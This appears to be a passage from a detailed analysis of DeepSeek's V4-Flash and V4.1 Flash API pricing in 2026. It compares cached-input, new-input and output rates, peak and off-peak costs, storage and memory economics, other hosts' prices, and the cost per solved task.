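The prices don't match the costs exactly, because DeepSeek doesn't charge separately for storage or for the HBM that a conversation occupies during decode. The cached-input rate therefore also has to cover the cost of storing text that nobody requests again. The output rate is the same for a context of a thousand tokens as for one of a million, although the longer context takes up far more memory.

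The price of output rose from twice that of new input with V4-Flash before August to three times after the August price increase, and then to four times with V4.1 Flash. The latest rise in this ratio fits the new architecture, which halves prefill for long prompts but uses all 40 layers for each output token.

V4.1 Flash's cached input costs one-fiftieth as much as new input. According to the prices Franzen lists, OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI charge a tenth of their normal input rate for cached tokens on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, respectively. With that tenfold discount, V4.1 Flash's cached input would cost 1.5 cents off-peak. Getting below one cent takes both a low input rate and an unusually large discount for cache hits.

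### How the price changed during 2026

All prices in this table are per million tokens, in the order cached input / new input / output:

| Date | Model | US dollars | Yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early V4 price list | V4-Flash | 0.028 / 0.14 / 0.28 | – |
| Until 16 August | V4-Flash | 0.0028 / 0.14 / 0.28 | 0.02 / 1 / 2 |
| From 17 August, off-peak | V4-Flash | 0.007 / 0.22 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 1.5 / 4.5 |
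| From 17 August, peak | V4-Flash | 0.014 / 0.44 / 1.32 | 0.1 / 3 / 9 |
| From 10 September, off-peak | V4.1 Flash | 0.003 / 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.02 / 1 / 4 |
| From 10 September, peak | V4.1 Flash | 0.006 / 0.30 / 1.20 | 0.04 / 2 / 8 |

The earliest rates come from *DeepSeek V4 Price*, a personal blog post by Super Jarvis. ChangeRadar, a site that tracks API prices, recorded the later dollar rates of $0.0028, $0.14 and $0.28. The official dollar prices for August are in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. A Chinese newspaper article, 北京商报's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026), lists the yuan prices up to August. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) lists the yuan prices for September.

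The August change introduced peak pricing. DeepSeek had earlier announced that it would charge double the regular price at peak times every day, according to karozieminski's *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*. It ultimately limited peak hours to weekdays but also raised off-peak rates. At peak times, output became 4.7 times as expensive as before, and cached input five times as expensive.

V4.1 Flash reversed most of the increase in input prices. Its off-peak input rates in yuan are the same as V4-Flash's before 17 August. In dollars they are about 7% higher, because the exchange rate implied by DeepSeek's price lists fell from about 7.1 yuan to the dollar to about 6.7 in September. Output is still much more expensive, at 2.1 times the earlier dollar rate off-peak and 4.3 times at peak.

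DeepSeek also planned to send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1 Flash from 14 September and charge the lower Flash rates for them. It dropped the plan before that date and kept V4-Pro at its existing prices, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a post from a company that rents out GPUs and sells access to models. DeepSeek charged the same price for the October weights as for the September ones. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, an entry in a catalog of AI models, still listed DeepSeek's September rates at the end of November.

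The price changes that some November headlines attribute to DeepSeek probably have nothing to do with its own rates. *DeepSeek raises R1 0528 prices, cuts V4.1 Flash prices* (overfeed.news, 2026) reported that V4.1 Flash had become 83% cheaper in a day. *DeepSeek raises OpenRouter prices on three V4 models* (overfeed.news, 2026) shows the output price of the October weights moving between about $0.11 and $0.50 four times in five days. These are prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, and a listed price there can change because a different host is now the cheapest.

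### What an agent session costs

Take an agent session with 10 million cached input tokens, 0.5 million new ones and 0.1 million output tokens. It costs this much under each price list:

| Price list | Cached input | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, early list | $0.280 | $0.070 | $0.028 | $0.378 |
| V4-Flash, until 16 August | $0.028 | $0.070 | $0.028 | $0.126 |
| V4-Flash, from 17 August, off-peak | $0.070 | $0.110 | $0.066 | $0.246 |
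| V4-Flash, from 17 August, peak | $0.140 | $0.220 | $0.132 | $0.492 |
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.030 | $0.075 | $0.060 | $0.165 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.060 | $0.150 | $0.120 | $0.330 |

V4.1 Flash costs a third less than V4-Flash did in late August, but its off-peak price is 31% higher than V4-Flash's was before then. Output accounts for 3.2 cents of that 3.9-cent increase.

Cached tokens make up 94% of this session's tokens but only 18% of its off-peak cost. Without a cache, the service would bill all 10.5 million input tokens at the full rate, and the session would cost $1.64, ten times as much.

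DeepSeek says charges for cache hits often make up a large share of an agent's costs. This is true of the coding tasks Wu and colleagues measured, where about 98.7% of the input was already in the cache. At V4.1 Flash's off-peak rates, an average run would cost 1.5 cents for cached input and 1.0 cent for new input, excluding output. At the August off-peak rates, the same input would have cost about 5 cents, so agents of this kind gained more from the September price cut than the example session did.

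The same session would cost $6 on Kimi K3, $8 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $10 on Claude Opus 5, excluding any charges for writing to the cache. These models are larger and more expensive, so the comparison reveals little about the effect of caching alone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is a closer competitor. Yotta Labs lists Luna's prices as $0.01 for cached input, $0.10 for new input and $0.50 for output, so the session would cost $0.20. V4.1 Flash is cheaper than Luna off-peak but considerably more expensive at peak times.

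### What it costs to keep a million tokens on disk

DeepSeek guarantees that saved global KV lasts at least 72 hours. For a million tokens that is 0.89 GB, and the cost of the disk space is roughly:

cost = size × price per GB × time kept ÷ service life of the disk

Assume that storage costs $500 per terabyte, including a share of the server around it, that it lasts five years (1,826 days), and that it is always full. Then:

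0.89 GB × $0.50 × 3 days ÷ 1,826 days ≈ $0.0007

Three days on disk would therefore cost about 0.07 cents, a quarter of what DeepSeek charges to read those million tokens once off-peak. This assumes a price of $500 per terabyte, but a single off-peak read would cover three days of storage at any price up to about $2,050 per terabyte.

V4-Flash's saved cache took up about eight times as much space as V4.1 Flash's. At $500 per terabyte, storing it for three days would have cost almost 0.6 cents. One read brought in about half that before August, so DeepSeek would have needed two or three reads within the three days to cover the disk space. Agents generate far more reads than that. In Wu and colleagues' coding tasks, the service read each saved token about 75 times on average. The smaller cache matters more for text that people come back to once or not at all, such as a report someone uploads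 to ask a single question.

The estimated disk cost is similarly low for DeepSeek's whole storage system. At $500 per terabyte, its cluster of about 100 PiB would cost $56 million, or about $31,000 a day over five years. If that cluster serves the 155 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports processing each day, and 97.2% of them are cache hits, the disks cost about 0.02 cents per million cached tokens read, or 7% of the off-peak price.

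### What the storage estimate leaves out

Backup copies and electricity would raise the estimate, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. The larger costs begin when a request arrives and the service has to move the saved cache to a GPU.

By DeepSeek's figures for its Huawei machines, a prefill card at full load takes in about 930,000 input tokens per second, about 904,000 of them from the cache. At 890 bytes per cached token, the card receives 0.8 GB of saved KV per second. With V4-Flash's global KV, the card would have to receive 3.2 GB per second, so DeepSeek would need a faster network or would have to leave part of the card's computing power idle.

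At off-peak yuan prices, one such card would earn about 65 yuan an hour from cached input and 94 yuan from new input. A cached token sells for one-fiftieth the price of a new one, but there are so many cached tokens that they provide about 40% of the card's input revenue.

Once loaded, the cache also takes up HBM, which costs far more than disk. Suppose a GPU with 192 GB of HBM costs $5 an hour, and each request is charged for its share of the memory. Keeping a million tokens in HBM would then cost about 0.04 cents per minute, about as much as storing them on disk for a day and a half. If a conversation stayed in HBM for ten minutes while the model reasoned, the memory would cost more than DeepSeek charges for loading the cache, and the price of output tokens would have to cover the difference. V4-Flash would need four times as much HBM for the same context.

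The estimate also assumes full disks, and the revenue figures assume fully loaded cards. A provider has to buy enough machines for its busiest hours and pays for them the rest of the time too.

### Did lower costs bring the price down?

DeepSeek says that V4.1 Flash lets it "serve more users at a lower cost" and that it is passing the savings on to customers. The September cuts fit this explanation fairly well:

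| | Change in off-peak price since August | Change in the work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | −57% | About 88% less disk space and 75% less data to load |
| New input | −32% | 38% fewer active parameters |
| Output | −9% | 23% more active parameters, but 75% less HBM for global KV |

DeepSeek cut the price most where the new design saves most. The small cut to the output price also makes sense, because each output token takes more computation than before, but a GPU can handle more long conversations at once.

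But cost alone doesn't explain the low price. DeepSeek cut the price of cached input on V4-Flash tenfold, from $0.028 to $0.0028, then raised it to $0.007 in August, even though the model's cache layout stayed the same. Better software may have lowered the cost of serving the model during those months, but it can't explain the increase.

DeepSeek said it raised prices in August "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). Wang Chao, founder of the Chinese think tank 文渊智库, told 北京商报 that large-scale use of the new models might make the service worse for users, and that higher prices were one way to prevent this. Both explanations suggest that DeepSeek was short of GPUs. If so, the August price depended more on how much work the available GPUs could do than on the cost of processing each token.

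V4.1 Flash would ease such a shortage because its smaller cache and reduced prefill computation let the same machines serve more requests. DeepSeek would then have less reason to limit demand with high prices. The memory savings may therefore have lowered the price as much by adding capacity as by cutting costs.

### Spare capacity and competition

Peak pricing applies from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays, which is 35 of the 168 hours in a week. DeepSeek has to pay for many of its machines whether or not anyone uses them, so outside those hours it can profitably sell their time for little more than the cost of electricity. The peak hours fall at night in the United States, so an American company can run most of its daytime work at the lower rate, using machines that Chinese customers leave idle.

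Spare capacity explains the difference between 0.3 and 0.6 cents, but not why the price is below one cent, since cached input costs less than one cent even at peak.

Competition also limits what DeepSeek can charge, especially for new input. When V4.1 Flash came out, Franzen listed two models with cheaper new input and output, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash and a version of Meta's Muse Spark. GPT-6 Luna then undercut V4.1 Flash's off-peak rates for both. DeepSeek didn't cut its prices in the following two months, so it evidently didn't feel it had to match the lowest price. DeepSeek's advantage is in cached input, for which Luna costs more than three times V4.1 Flash's off-peak rate.

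### Is DeepSeek selling at a loss?

DeepSeek hasn't published its costs for V4.1 Flash, but it has published figures for older models. In March 2025, it described a day of serving V3 and R1 on about 1,800 Nvidia H800 GPUs. At an assumed $2 per GPU per hour, the GPUs cost $87,072 for the day. If DeepSeek had billed every token at R1's prices, it would have earned $562,027, for a theoretical profit of 545% of cost. Its real revenue was much lower, because V3 was cheaper than R1, DeepSeek gave discounts at night, and people could use its website and app for free.

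That theoretical revenue is about $13 per GPU per hour. DeepSeek's recent figures for V4.1 Flash are higher, at 117.9 yuan per hour (about $18) for an Ascend card and 318.1 yuan (about $48) for the unnamed rival card, both at off-peak prices. Even if the rival card cost $10 an hour to run, five times the 2025 assumption, DeepSeek would keep most of the revenue.

These figures make it unlikely that DeepSeek loses money on each request. They leave out free users, idle hours, research and training, so the company as a whole could still be losing money. They also come from DeepSeek, which has an interest in looking profitable. Rai reports that the company was raising a lot of money in August and preparing to go public. Investors might want higher margins, or they might accept thin ones for a while for faster growth.

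The early price of V4-Flash was more likely a subsidy, at least for cached input. By the storage estimate above, $0.0028 wouldn't have covered three days of disk space for text that a customer read only once. With the smaller cache, DeepSeek can charge almost the same price without relying on repeated reads.

### What other hosts charge for the same weights

Anyone can run V4.1 Flash and sell access to it, so other companies' prices offer some evidence of what it costs to serve. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed*, a comparison on ModelIndex.ai, listed 31 providers on 8 October. The table below combines its prices with those in Merge's catalog and applies them to the example session:

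| Host | Cached / new / output, per million tokens | Example session |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, off-peak | $0.0021 / $0.105 / $0.42 | $0.12 |
| Luminal | $0.0027 / $0.135 / $0.54 | $0.15 |
| DeepInfra, with a 30% discount | $0.0042 / $0.14 / $0.42 | $0.15 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.003 / $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.17 |
| Relace (October) | $0.01 / $0.018 / $1.00 | $0.21 |
| Decart (October) | $0.018 / $0.09 / $0.18 | $0.24 |
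| Novita AI | $0.006 / $0.30 / $1.20 | $0.33 |
| CoreWeave (October) | $0.03 / $0.20 / $0.65 | $0.47 |
| Alibaba (October) | $0.03 / $0.30 / $1.20 | $0.57 |

At least twelve hosts besides DeepSeek sold cached input for less than one cent in October. Luminal charges slightly less than DeepSeek at all hours of the day. Either these companies can cover their costs at such prices, or several of them are losing money at the same time to win customers.

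However, many hosts seem to base their prices on DeepSeek's, so these prices aren't independent evidence. Luminal charges exactly 90% of DeepSeek's off-peak rate for all three items, and Pareto charges 70%. Novita and Telnyx charge DeepSeek's peak rates at all hours. If each host set its prices from its own costs, the ratios between the three items would probably vary much more.

CoreWeave and Alibaba, which set their own price structures, charge ten times DeepSeek's off-peak rate for cached input but no more than twice its rate for new input. Storing and loading the cache may cost them more, since DeepSeek has a huge storage cluster built for this purpose. They may also simply be keeping their discount for cached input at or near the usual level.

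Relace had the cheapest new input in October, at $0.018, but the example session costs more there than at DeepSeek off-peak because Relace charges more for cached input and output. Relace was also slow, at 23 output tokens per second compared with 189 at CoreWeave. For a customer running agents, the cost of a whole session and the speed are therefore more useful to compare than the advertised input price.

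Doubleword, which mainly processes work in batches, sells the older V4-Flash at $0.02 for cached input, $0.09 for new input and $0.18 for output. It charges less than half of DeepSeek's August off-peak rate for new input and little more than a quarter for output. If Doubleword isn't selling at a loss, DeepSeek had a comfortable margin on both in August. DeepSeek was cheaper only for cached input.

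### What a completed task costs

A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Before the August price increase, V4-Flash's July version cost 3 cents per task on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, while GPT-5.6 Luna cost 5 cents, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. At the new off-peak rates, the same V4-Flash tokens would have cost between 4.7 and 7.5 cents, depending on the mix of input and output.

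On a later edition of the index, V4.1 Flash wrote an average of 89,000 tokens per task, which cost 5.3 cents off-peak for output alone. V4-Pro wrote an average of 55,000, which cost 10.9 cents at its off-peak rate of $1.98 per million. V4.1 Flash's price per output token is less than a third of V4-Pro's, but because it writes more tokens, its output costs about half as much per task.

A task that fails still costs money, so success rates matter too. On DeepSWE, the software engineering test, V4-Flash solved 54.4% of tasks and V4.1 Flash solved 74.2%. Suppose that every attempt by either model used as many tokens as the example session. At off-peak rates where they apply, the cost per solved task would be:

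| Price list | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, until 16 August | $0.126 | $0.23 |
| V4-Flash, from 17 August | $0.246 | $0.45 |
| V4.1 Flash | $0.165 | $0.22 |

On these assumptions, V4.1 Flash costs slightly less per solved task than V4-Flash did even at its lowest price. The saving comes from its higher success rate, not its smaller cache. DeepSeek attributes the higher success rate mostly to better training data.

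Customers can also reduce the cost by asking the model to reason less. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes an effort setting from 1 to 100, and DeepSeek's own service offers three levels: low (50), high (75) and max (100). During training, each reasoning token reduced the model's reward, and the reduction was larger at lower settings. This taught the model to keep its reasoning short when the setting is low.

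Raising the effort from 25 to 100 makes the output about 2.5 times as long. Whether that is worth paying for depends on how hard the task is. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, average output grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. At the off-peak rate, the output cost per correct answer rose only slightly, from 6.9 to 7.9 cents.

On DeepSWE, by contrast, the higher setting raises the success rate only from 66.0% to 74.2%. It uses 2.5 times as much output per attempt, so the output cost per solved task more than doubles. Each additional solved task costs the customer as much in extra output as about 18 attempts at the lower setting.

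DeepSeek recommends the maximum setting only for the hardest tasks. The last step up to 100 makes an agent's output 1.6 to 1.8 times as long but improves results only slightly. In the example session, using the next-lowest setting would reduce the output from 100,000 tokens to about 60,000 and the off-peak cost from 16.5 cents to about 14. By comparison, making cached input free would save 3 cents.

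The October weights made tasks cheaper without a price cut. Yotta Labs reports that they produce shorter outputs and raise the DeepSWE score from 74.2 to 77.0, so a customer pays for fewer output tokens per attempt and needs slightly fewer attempts per solved task.
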